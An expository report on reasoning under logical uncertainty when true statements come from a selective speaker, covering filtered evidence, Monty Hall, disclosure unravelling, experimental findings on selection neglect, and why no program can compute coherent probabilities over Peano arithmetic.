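# Reasoning under logical uncertainty when statements come from a strategic speaker

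## What is the listener uncertain about, and why does it matter who is talking?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth or falsity follows from what a reasoner already accepts, when the reasoner has not had the time or computing power to work it out. For example, suppose N is a thousand-digit whole number picked without regard to its factors. The digits of N and the rules of arithmetic determine whether its number of prime factors, counting repeats, is even or odd (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). A reasoner that cannot factor N can still reasonably assign "even" a probability of about 50%, because about half of all large numbers have an even count and nobody knows a quick way to find the answer without the factors.

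Probabilities of this sort can be better or worse even though nothing random is involved. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that before any test division, the chance that a large N is prime is about 1 divided by its natural logarithm, or roughly 1 in 2,300 for a thousand-digit number. Most people would likewise give each possible value of a very remote digit of π a probability of 10%, although mathematicians have never proved that the digits of π are evenly spread.

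A reasoner with limited computing power gets much of its mathematics from sources such as colleagues, textbooks, and programs that search for proofs. We call the reasoner the listener and the source of the statements the speaker. If the speaker states only truths but chooses which ones to state and in what order, how much should each statement change the listener's probabilities? This question belongs to logic, probability theory, and agent foundations, the mathematical study of reasoners that are themselves limited parts of the world they reason about.

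### Why ordinary probability theory does not cover it

The laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A if A implies B. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A reasoner that obeys the law must then be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same problem arises with factoring N. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) note in *Inductive Coherence* that the standard axioms of arithmetic prove the output of any computation that eventually stops, and factoring is such a computation. A reasoner whose probabilities respect everything the axioms prove must therefore assign 0 or 1, not 50%, to "N has an even number of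 prime factors", even before it factors N.

Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience. Probabilities that meet it can express uncertainty about mathematics only where the axioms leave a question open. Yuan describes this as uncertainty over which of the many structures satisfying the axioms is the "true" system of natural numbers. Every provable statement holds in all of those structures, so these probabilities can't express uncertainty about the digits of π.

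Logical uncertainty also makes learning harder. To test a hypothesis against an observation, a Bayesian reasoner needs to know how probable the hypothesis makes that observation. A physicist who had the right equations but couldn't solve them would not know how much a measurement supported them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) states the usual assumption: "A Bayesian knows the consequences of all of its beliefs."

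The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a milder rule, under which a reasoner must respect an implication only after proving it. This seems right but incomplete. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and their co-authors object that it leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is the whole question for a listener that cannot factor N.

### Proof, computation and updating

This report uses Peano arithmetic (PA) throughout as its example of a mathematical theory. Its axioms cover zero, the step from one number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. By induction, a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and if, whenever it holds of a number, it also holds of the next. PA has infinitely many axioms because each formula has its own induction axiom, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that a mechanical procedure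 can always check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a sequence of sentences is a proof.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A sentence that PA proves | "There is no largest prime" |
| Refutable sentence | A sentence whose negation PA proves | "91 is prime" (it is 7 × 13) |
| Undecidable sentence | A sentence such that PA proves neither it nor its negation | "No proof in PA ends in 0 = 1", coded as a statement about numbers |
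| Computable | A program that always halts gives the answer, or, for a probability, gives it to any accuracy | Whether a given number is prime |
| Computably enumerable | A program can list the members of the set one after another, though it may never confirm that something is not a member | The theorems of PA, listed by running through all possible proofs |
| Updating by conditional probability | On learning B, replace the probability of A with P(A and B) ÷ P(B) | "N is divisible by 21" goes from 1/21 to 1/3 on learning that 7 divides N |

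The undecidable example comes from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and relies on the assumption that PA proves nothing false. Adding that sentence to PA as a new axiom gives a larger theory with undecidable sentences of its own.

"N has an even number of prime factors" is either provable or refutable in PA, so the listener can settle it with enough time. If a sentence is undecidable, no amount of searching for proofs in PA will help. The listener often cannot tell whether a sentence is undecidable. If a program that lists theorems has run for a year without printing a sentence or its negation, it may print one of them tomorrow or never. No program that always halts can even answer "yes" to all theorems and "no" to all refutable sentences, so no computable probabilities can agree with everything PA proves.

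### Who is talking

The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's article, gave an everyday example of updating on a mathematical fact. Someone has worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip sliced off, and is 50% sure it is correct. A friend remarks that the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring when the height is set to zero. A correct formula must pass this test, and Corfield puts the chance that the formula is wrong and passes anyway at 10%. The probability that the formula is correct rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

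The calculation assumes that the friend picked the flat ring without knowing how the test would turn out. But the friend might instead want to be encouraging, try five special cases, and plan to report one success and keep quiet about any failures. On Corfield's numbers, a wrong formula passes any one test a fifth of the time, so if the tests are independent, it passes at least one of the five about 67% of the time. The friend's report is the same true sentence as before, but it is now much weaker evidence and should raise the probability only to about 60%.

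Speakers differ in how they choose what to say. An indifferent speaker chooses statements by a procedure that depends neither on the truth of the matter in question nor on what the listener will come to believe. A program that prints the digits of π in order is an example, at least for a listener wondering about a later digit. An interested but honest speaker states only truths, but picks them for their effect on what the listener believes. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that might contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to say anything false but does not require full disclosure, so the arguer mentions the blue stamp on the box, which appears more often on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones, and leaves out any evidence that the box is empty. True information selected this way is called filtered evidence. A lying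 speaker can also make false statements, such as claiming that an unstamped box has a blue stamp.

In mathematics, lies are in one respect easier to guard against than the selective reporting of truths. The listener can demand a proof of every statement and check it line by line, which is mechanical work even if the speaker took years to find the proof. This prevents a liar from passing off a falsehood as a theorem. But checking proofs doesn't reveal which theorems an honest speaker has left out, since every theorem they present will pass.

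To correct for selection, the listener has to ask what the speaker would have said had the facts been different. This is sometimes easy to work out. *Embedded Agency* describes a game in which Alice receives a random card, High or Low, and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability that it is high. Alice wants that probability to be low. If Bob knows that she shows every low card, he can infer that a hidden card is high.

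Silence is much harder to interpret when it concerns a conjecture instead of the card. A speaker who offers no proof of the conjecture may be hiding one, may not have found it yet, or may have none to find. To weigh these possibilities, the listener must work out what the speaker would have been able to prove, and would have chosen to mention, if the conjecture were true and if it were false. That requires much of the mathematics that the listener could not do in the first place. But if the listener ignores how the speaker chooses theorems and simply conditions on each one as it arrives, the speaker can drive the listener's belief in a still unsettled sentence as close to 0 or 1 as the speaker likes, without lying.

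### The listener's own theorem prover

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, thought that even a listener working alone might not be safe. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* he proved a version of the manipulation result, using "troll" to mean an honest speaker who orders truths so as to move a belief. He added that outside trolls worried him less than the possibility that mathematicians might be "trolling themselves".

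A listener that runs a theorem prover receives theorems in some order, perhaps shortest proofs first, and updates on each. The prover doesn't choose theorems to influence the listener, but its search procedure determines their order, and the early ones may not be a fair sample of those that bear on a given sentence. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the original. Learning this may reasonably lower someone's belief in the axiom, because it rules out the possibility that the axiom is true and the paradox false. If a prover happens to reach an axiom's strange consequences long before its welcome ones, the listener could doubt the axiom for a long time merely because of the search order.

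The manipulation matters because it also works on many sentences that the prover will later prove or refute, right up to the moment it does so. A listener could be nearly certain that N has an even number of prime factors until the factoring program finishes and shows that the count is odd. For this reason, Demski did not accept the argument that the manipulation doesn't matter because beliefs about undecidable sentences are never tested and the prover will eventually settle the rest.

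Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the problem was updating on information without considering its source. A person estimating the mix of colours in a ball pit should reason differently if someone else is choosing which balls to hold up. Similarly, a listener that expected a run of theorems unfavourable to x would not need to adjust its beliefs much when they came. Demski found this plausible but wrote that he had not yet found a good way to model it.

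The listener can read its own prover's program, but this helps less than one would hope, because even complete knowledge of the search procedure doesn't let it foresee which theorems will turn up first. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, in the abstract published with MIRI's *New report* (2015), describe a logically uncertain reasoner as one that reasons as if it knew a program without knowing what the program outputs. The listener is in that position towards its prover.

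### A short history

According to *Logical Induction* (2016), the complaint that coherent probabilities require logical omniscience goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. Savage, Hacking, Glymour, Garber and Eells pursued it over the following decades, partly as the "problem of old evidence", which asks how a theory can gain support from a fact already known. From about 2013, researchers at MIRI took it up as a question about what a program could do, and that year Sawin and Demski showed that one attractive way of assigning probabilities to logical sentences has no computable approximation. In 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that the group could achieve two desirable properties separately but had trouble achieving both at once. *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, followed that September. It constructs a computable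 sequence of probability assignments that no efficient bettor with limited losses can exploit for unlimited profit. The manipulation results also date from 2016. In 2018, *An Untrollable Mathematician* presented a prior (a set of starting probabilities) devised by Sam Eisenstat that no ordering of truths can push to an extreme. In 2020, Demski turned to filtered evidence, arguing that a listener able to learn patterns in what it hears cannot also compute everything an honest speaker's words imply. The older conflict between expressive languages and computable probabilities remains. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) looked for a weaker system of probabilities over the language of arithmetic that would avoid this conflict, but the most natural candidate they found is definable in arithmetic and still not computable.

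## Should the listener update on the statement, or on the fact that it was said?

The standard answer in probability theory is to update on the fact that the speaker said X. If the speaker is honest, the listener learns that X is true and that the speaker chose X out of all the true things they could have said. Yudkowsky describes the rule as keeping only the possible worlds in which a speaker following a particular procedure uttered the sentence. These are usually fewer than the worlds in which the sentence is true.

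Let w stand for one complete way the facts might be. The rule is then:

P(w, given that the speaker said X) = P(w) × P(the speaker says X, if w is the case) ÷ P(the speaker says X)

A listener that updates on X itself leaves out the middle factor. It discards every w in which X is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion, as if the speaker were equally likely to say X in all of them. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, call this naive conditioning, and much of their paper is about when it gives the right answer.

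### Monty Hall

The best-known case in which the naive update goes wrong is the Monty Hall puzzle, which Marilyn vos Savant made famous in her magazine column. A car is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and asks whether the contestant wants to switch to door 2.

A naive contestant updates on "the car is not behind door 3". Doors 1 and 2 each started with a probability of 1/3, so the contestant now assigns 1/2 to each and sees no reason to switch.

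To update on what the host did, the contestant needs to know how the host chooses. Suppose he always opens one of the two doors the contestant did not pick, never reveals the car, and chooses between them at random if both hide goats.

| Car is behind | Probability at the start | Chance that the host opens door 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
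| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1/2. Dividing each by this total gives door 1 a probability of 1/3 and door 2 a probability of 2/3, so the contestant should switch. The host was twice as likely to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, because then he had no other choice.

The same open door can be different evidence if the host follows a different rule. Yudkowsky considers a host who opens a particular door regardless of what is behind it. If that door reveals a goat, the other two are equally likely to hide the prize. He also considers a host who opens a door only when the contestant's first pick was right. If that host opens a door, the contestant should certainly stay.

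A related puzzle gives a quick way to notice a mistaken update. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and a does not know which two. He asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die. Naive conditioning lowers a's chance of execution from 2/3 to 1/2 whether the jailer says "b" or "c". But if either answer would lower his chance to 1/2, he could have lowered it without asking, which is absurd. If the jailer chooses at random when both b and c are to die, the correct probability after either answer is still 2/3.

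### When the naive update is right

The middle factor in the rule, the chance of hearing X in w, cancels if it is the same for every w in which X is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, because the speaker "coarsens" an exact fact into a vaguer statement, and the chance of hearing that statement does not depend on the details it leaves out. The naive update on X agrees with the correct one if and only if the condition holds for X.

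Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition holds regardless of the speaker's habits only if no two of the available statements can be true together. For example, a speaker who must report whether N has an even or an odd number of prime factors has only one true report to give. If two available statements can both be true, the speaker has a choice, and the listener needs to know something about how they make it.

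In many cases the speaker has no way of choosing statements that satisfies the condition. Suppose the speaker always makes exactly one statement and the condition holds for every statement. Then each statement has a single number, the chance that the speaker makes it when it is true. For any given w, the numbers for the statements true in w must add up to 1. In the Monty Hall puzzle, let a be the number for "the car is not behind door 2" and b the number for "the car is not behind door 3".

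- If the car is behind door 2, only the second statement is available, so b = 1.
- If the car is behind door 3, only the first is available, so a = 1.
- If the car is behind door 1, both are available, so a + b = 1.

These equations contradict each other, so no host can make the naive update right for both doors. If the host opens door 3 whenever he can, the naive update is right when he opens door 3. But when he opens door 2, the car must be behind door 3, and the naive contestant still gives that a probability of 1/2.

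*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) has an example with a die. The speaker reports either "it is 1, 2, 3 or 4" or "it is 3, 4, 5 or 6", and tosses a coin between them if both are true. On hearing the first report, a naive listener gives 3 a probability of 1/4. The correct answer is 1/6, because a 3 leads to the other report half of the time.

Grünwald and Halpern show that, for any two statements the speaker sometimes makes, the condition can hold for both only if the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. With three statements, the condition can hold in a few more cases. For example, if exactly two of the three are always true and any pair might be the true one, the condition holds only if the speaker chooses between the two true statements with equal probability. In general, n statements give n unknowns and as many as 2ⁿ − 1 equations, so there is often no solution unless the listener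 rules out some of the possibilities in advance.

Statisticians still use the condition often, because some ways of collecting data satisfy it. The simplest is to choose a test without regard to the truth and always report the result. Someone does this if they draw one number from a list at random, factor it and announce "even" or "odd". Grünwald and Halpern also describe a more general procedure, in which the speaker may discard a result and test again, as long as the overall chance of discarding a result is the same whatever the truth is. They prove that this procedure covers every case in which the condition holds. The friend who tried five special cases of the cone formula and didn't mention the failures was not following this procedure, because there would be more failures to discard if the formula were wrong.

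A listener cannot, in general, tell from the reports alone whether the condition holds, as Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997. Whatever the frequencies of the different reports, some assignment of probabilities to the underlying facts satisfies the condition and produces those frequencies. Grünwald and Halpern add that such an assignment may have to give probability 0 to things the listener considered possible. The listener can therefore sometimes reject the condition, but only by relying on its own opinions about the facts.

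Medical trials run into this problem when patients drop out. A researcher who assumes the drug would have affected them the same way as everyone else is assuming coarsening at random. In one study that Grünwald and Halpern cite, the physicians judged that the drug had affected the dropouts very differently.

### A hundred factorisations

A listener is given 100 numbers, all too large for the listener to factor. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The listener wants to know whether the total is positive, which requires at least 51 scores of +1, and treats each score as a fair coin flip. A 50–50 split, which makes the total zero, has a probability of 0.0796, so the listener's initial probability of a positive total is (1 − 0.0796) ÷ 2, or about 0.460.

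The speaker now shows the factorisations of 30 of the numbers. The listener can check them by multiplying the factors and testing that they are prime, which is far easier than finding them. All 30 score +1.

A naive listener treats those 30 scores as settled and the other 70 as fair coin flips. The total is then positive if at least 21 of the 70 are +1. The expected number is 35, with a standard deviation of about 4.2, so 20 or fewer would be more than three standard deviations below the mean. The probability of that is about 0.0002, so the naive listener assigns a probability of about 0.9998 to a positive total.

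Now suppose that the listener knows that the speaker factored all 100 numbers and intended to show 30 favourable ones, chosen at random from the favourable ones, whenever there were at least 30 to show. The chance of there being at least 30 is about 0.99998. If the total is positive, the speaker is certain to have enough. By the rule, the probability of a positive total is therefore

0.4602 × 1 ÷ 0.99998 ≈ 0.4602

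The display raised the listener's probability by less than one part in 100,000, because it was almost certain to happen whether or not the total was positive.

Small details of the speaker's procedure can matter a lot. Suppose the speaker goes down the list in order and shows the first 30 favourable numbers. The listener can infer that every number skipped along the way scores −1. If the thirtieth favourable number is in 45th place, the listener knows of 30 scores of +1 and 15 of −1, and the probability of a positive total is about 0.97. If it is in 60th place, the known scores cancel, and the probability is about 0.44. The naive listener would assign a probability of 0.9998 in both cases.

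Suppose the listener doesn't know which sort of speaker it has met. It starts out 99.9% sure that the speaker is indifferent and picked the 30 numbers before factoring any of them. It gives the remaining 0.1% to the selective speaker who chooses at random among favourable numbers. An indifferent speaker would get 30 favourable scores about once in a billion tries, so after seeing them, the listener puts the odds that the speaker was selecting at about a million to one and is back at 0.46. A small amount of suspicion is enough because, under the fair-coin assumption, an indifferent speaker is so unlikely to get these scores. If the listener thought the numbers might share some unknown property that makes all their scores +1, it would have to weigh that explanation too.

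A listener that ignored the factorisations would also have stayed at 0.460. Grünwald and Halpern mention ignoring the extra information as a serious alternative to the naive update, and say that in many situations it does better in a precise sense. Ignoring the information seems right when the speaker is obviously selective, but would waste it if the speaker were indifferent.

### The clever arguer stops talking

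In the last example the listener got nearly all of its information from knowing the speaker's procedure. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or towards tails, landing on the favoured side two thirds of the time. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th tosses came up heads. He says that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything. Three possible procedures give:

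| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Decided on tosses 4, 6 and 9 in advance | 8/9, or 89% |
| Reports three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head | 1/17, or 6% |

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. In the first case the listener has seen three heads, so the odds are 8 to 1. In the last case it can infer that the other seven tosses were tails, so the odds become 16 to 1 against. In the middle case the report is only weak evidence, because ten tosses give at least three heads 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads and 70% of the time if it favours tails.

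In Yudkowsky's essay about a clever arguer hired to sell a box that might contain a diamond, the listener must also decide what to believe while the arguer is still talking. One reader suggested that the listener should lower the probability of a diamond as soon as the arguer begins, to make up for the one-sided case to come. Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought the probability should start at one half, rise with each point the arguer makes, and drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener learns only then that there are no more points.

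A small calculation supports his claim. Suppose a box can have up to four favourable signs, and the arguer mentions every sign it has, one at a time.

| Number of favourable signs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the box contains a diamond | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| If the box is empty | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The listener starts with a 50% probability that the box holds a diamond. The first sign rules out a box with no signs and raises the probability to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.6), or 62.5%. The second sign raises it to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the arguer then says "therefore", the listener knows the box has exactly two signs. Exactly two signs are equally likely with or without a diamond, so the probability falls back to 50%. But if a fire alarm cuts the arguer off after the second sign, the listener has learned nothing about whether there was a third and should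 stay at 75%.

Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument on the grounds that someone selected it. A blue stamp is still evidence, especially for a listener who already knows the best arguments on the other side. He thinks hearing two clever arguers with opposite aims is almost as good as hearing one curious investigator, at least when the question has only two sides. In the example of the 100 numbers, an opponent who had also factored all of them could show every −1, and the listener could then count them.

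### What silence reveals

So far the speaker has always said something. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument about a speaker who may choose to say nothing. Grossman wrote about sellers who know the quality of their products, and Milgrom's paper is titled *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality, can prove it at no cost, and cannot lie. The seller wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible, and the buyer knows all this.

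1. If sellers of every quality kept quiet, the buyer would estimate 3, the average. A seller with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing it.
2. Once those sellers show their quality, silence means 1, 2 or 3, and the estimate falls to 2. The seller with a 3 now does better by showing it.
3. Silence then means 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so the seller with a 2 shows it as well.
4. Only a seller with a 1 has no reason to speak, and the buyer can treat silence as proof of the lowest quality.

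Economists call this unravelling. If the argument works, selection does the buyer no harm, since the buyer learns the exact value every time. But the argument requires the buyer to be certain that the seller has evidence. Ronald Dye (1985) considered what happens when the seller may have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. A seller with a low value can then stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no evidence.

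If the scale of values is the same but the seller has a 50% chance of having no evidence, sellers who can prove a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and those who can prove a higher value do so. Out of every ten sellers, five have no evidence, and their products average 3. Two more stay silent, one with a 1 and one with a 2. The average quality among silent sellers is therefore (5 × 3 + 1 + 2) ÷ 7, or about 2.57. A seller with a 2 gains by staying silent and a seller with a 3 does not, so no seller has a reason to change.

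| Chance that the seller has no evidence | Values that stay hidden | Buyer's estimate on hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.57 |
| 90% | 1 and 2 | 2.94 |

As the chance of having no evidence grows, silence becomes less informative and the estimate moves back towards 3. The buyer can still calculate the estimate exactly, but only if they know the figure in the first column.

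### How people do it

Unravelling also depends on listeners being suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. One player chose whether to disclose private information, and another then acted on what was or wasn't disclosed. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected the receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback. If buyers treat silence as a 2.5, a seller with a 2 does better to keep quiet, and the unravelling stops there. A column on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

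In that game the receivers had to guess how the other player would behave. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) removed this difficulty by having a computer do the selecting and telling participants exactly how it worked. The computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants at the University of Bonn earned money for estimating the average. They first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others at random if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this procedure correctly before they could start.

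In one of the eight tasks, participants first saw 150. Those who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average. The best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. A control group of 38 people saw the same numbers, with 70 in place of each hidden one, and their median answer was 110. The 74 people who had to work out the hidden numbers for themselves had a median of 120.

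Enke then scored all the answers from 0, for the correct estimate, to 1, for ignoring the hidden numbers completely. The two groups differed by 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the statistical method. This difference lowered the second group's expected earnings from the estimates to €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the control group.

Few people made half of the correction, although the average of 120 in the example might suggest that they did. Across three versions of the experiment with selected numbers, about half of the participants followed a rule that Enke could identify. Of these, 87% made either the full correction or none.

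Enke's further tests mostly suggest that the correction never occurred to participants, not that they found it too hard. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they could not see reduced the error by about half. Making the arithmetic harder increased the error, although working out what was hidden was no harder than before. Many people ignored the hidden numbers even when the computer had chosen at random what to show, so that there was no selection to correct for. Feedback on six earlier tasks had no visible effect. It's not clear how this fits with the suggestion by Jin and colleagues that repeated feedback matters, since the tasks were different and Enke's participants had only three rounds of feedback, each covering two tasks.

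Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found the same neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes. The neglect was worse when the others were more sophisticated.

These results concern people. A program could have the correction built in, but only if someone knows how the speaker selects what to say. Enke's finding about effort still seems likely to apply to programs, because a listener with limited computing power also has to divide it between working through what it has heard and considering why it heard that.

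### Which proofs could the speaker have found?

Proofs can be hard to find, so a speaker may have none to show even when a conjecture is true. Suppose a speaker wants the listener to believe a conjecture and would show a proof if they had one, but has shown nothing. The listener initially gives the conjecture a 50% chance of being true. Let p be the chance that the speaker would have found a proof if the conjecture were true. If it is false, the speaker has no proof to show. After the speaker's silence, the listener should therefore lower the probability that the conjecture is true to (1 − p) ÷ (2 − p). This is about 9% if p is 0.9, but about 47% if p is 0.1, because the speaker would probably have been silent even if the conjecture were true.

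The buyer in Dye's version might estimate the figure corresponding to p from experience with other sellers, but the listener would need much of the mathematics it cannot do to estimate p. If Peano arithmetic (PA) proves neither the conjecture nor its negation, even a speaker who could search every proof in PA would find no proof either way, so their silence would not count against the conjecture.

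Grünwald and Halpern point out that a listener may not be able to list the things the speaker might have said. Their example is Judy Benjamin, a lost soldier in a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Headquarters radios her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area. Before the call, she almost certainly would not have thought of this as a possible message, let alone worked out under what circumstances headquarters would send it. A theorem can be unexpected in the same way, for instance because it uses a concept the listener has never considered. *Robust Probability Updating* offers update rules for a listener that knows the naive update is wrong but does not know how the speaker chooses what to say.

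Grünwald and Halpern also say that their model ignores limits on computing, which are a large part of the difficulty for a logically uncertain listener. To apply the rule, the listener must judge how likely the speaker would be to say X in each way the facts might be, and when the facts are mathematical, all but one of those ways are impossible. This caused no trouble in the example of the 100 numbers. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of scores agrees with arithmetic, but the listener could easily say what the speaker would have shown in any of them. It is much less clear what a speaker who searches for proofs would have proved if some true statement of arithmetic had been false. Even where the rule has a definite answer, Demski's 2020 argument implies that the listener may be unable to compute it.

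## Why can no program hold fully coherent probabilities over arithmetic?

A listener needs starting probabilities for the possible facts before updating on what a speaker chose to say. In mathematics, the strictest standard for these probabilities is full coherence. Probabilities over the sentences of arithmetic are fully coherent if every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) has probability 1 and if, whenever PA proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that at least one is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Sentences that PA refutes therefore have probability 0.

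*The two update problem part 1* gives a compact form of the addition rule, which it credits to Paul Christiano. For any sentences A and B, the probability of A equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

Fully coherent probabilities exist, but no program can compute them. The proof takes only a few steps.

### Theorems and refutable sentences

Two disjoint sets are computably inseparable if no program that always halts answers "yes" to every member of one and "no" to every member of the other, even if it may answer either way about everything else. If PA is consistent, its theorems and its refutable sentences are computably inseparable.

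To see why, suppose that someone offers a program S that always halts and claims that it separates the two sets. We can use S to write another program, D, which does the following:

1. D constructs the sentence "D prints 1". It can do this because a program can contain a description of its own text, as Stephen Kleene proved in 1938.
2. D runs S on that sentence.
3. If S answers "yes", D prints 0. If S answers "no", D prints 1.

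Since S always halts, so does D, and PA can prove what D prints by retracing the computation. If S answers "yes", D prints 0, so PA refutes "D prints 1" and S should have answered "no". If S answers "no", D prints 1, so PA proves "D prints 1" and S should have answered "yes". Either way, S gives the wrong answer about a sentence that PA settles.

Anyone can settle the sentence by running D, and another program could easily answer it correctly. But that program would be wrong about a different sentence, built in the same way from the program's own text.

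### From answers to probabilities

Suppose a program could compute fully coherent probabilities to any accuracy. We could then approximate any sentence's probability to within 1/4 and answer "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. The result would be at least 3/4 for theorems and at most 1/4 for refutable sentences, so the procedure would separate the two. No program can do that, so no program can compute the probabilities. An undecidable sentence with a probability of exactly 1/2 causes no difficulty, because the approximation is a definite number and either answer is acceptable.

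This argument relies only on a gap between the probabilities of theorems and those of refutable sentences, and doesn't use the addition rule. It therefore also rules out a listener that gives every theorem at least 51% and every refutable sentence at most 49%.

Without a gap, the task is possible but pointless. Suppose a listener goes through all the proofs in PA in some fixed order. It gives a sentence a probability of 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ if the nth proof is the first to prove it, 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ if the nth proof is the first to refute it, and 1/2 if no proof does either. A program can compute these probabilities to any accuracy by checking enough proofs, but at most six theorems get a probability above 51%.

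### Permission to abstain

A listener might try to avoid the problem by declining to answer hard questions. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) studies question-answering systems, such as language models, that must always reply "yes", "no" or "I do not know". Imamura shows that such a system still cannot answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence. If it did, its "yes" answers would include every theorem and no refutable sentence, so treating "I do not know" as "no" would separate the two sets.

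A system that never gives a wrong definite answer must therefore abstain on some sentences that PA proves or refutes, not only on undecidable ones. For the same reason, it doesn't help a listener to use a probability of 1/2 to mean "I do not know".

A procedure that may run forever can do better by searching through all proofs and answering only when it finds a proof of the sentence or its negation. Its answers are always correct, and it eventually answers for every theorem and every refutable sentence, but it searches forever if the sentence is undecidable. Imamura adds that even such a procedure fails for some pairs of sets that are harder to list than the theorems of PA.

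The obstacle also depends on which part of mathematics the sentences are about. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is called Presburger arithmetic, and a program can decide whether each sentence in it is true. Alfred Tarski found such a program for the real numbers with both addition and multiplication. In these cases the listener could give every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

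Imamura presents the argument as a direct consequence of older results and credits the inseparability of theorems and refutable sentences to Raymond Smullyan (1958). The result is worst-case, and we can't infer from it how often any particular system will be wrong or have to abstain.

### How much must the probabilities respect?

Mercier and colleagues approach the same problem from the philosophy of science. In work beginning in 1956, Hilary Putnam wanted probabilities that covered a language rich enough for science and were accessible enough for a learning machine to use. Mercier and colleagues ask how accessible such probabilities can be under different requirements.

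Being definable in arithmetic is a much weaker condition on probabilities than being computable. Probabilities are definable if some formula of arithmetic specifies them, even if no program can compute them. For example, the formula "some number codes a proof of x" defines the set of theorems, although no program can decide which sentences belong to it.

| What the probabilities must respect | How accessible they can be |
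|---|---|
| All truths about the standard numbers 0, 1, 2, … | Not even definable in arithmetic |
| All theorems of PA, plus Gaifman's condition | Not even definable in arithmetic |
| All theorems of PA | Computable in the limit, but not computable |

The requirement in the top row comes from a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. They studied uncertainty about the empirical world and treated arithmetic as fixed. Every possible world in their framework contains the same standard numbers, so every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 and every falsehood has probability 0. If a formula of arithmetic could define these probabilities, then "x has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define that truth, because we could use such a formula to build a sentence that is true exactly if it is not true.

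Gaifman and Snir knew this. They proposed calling probabilities definable if a formula specifies their values on simple empirical sentences, since those values determine all the rest. Mercier and colleagues object that these simple sentences contain no arithmetic except names for numbers. The point of adding arithmetic was to have probabilities for more complicated claims, and those probabilities are still undefinable.

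### Gaifman's condition

Gaifman's condition, which he introduced in 1964, connects claims about all numbers to claims about particular numbers:

P(A holds for some x) = the limit, as n grows, of P(A(0) or A(1) or … or A(n))

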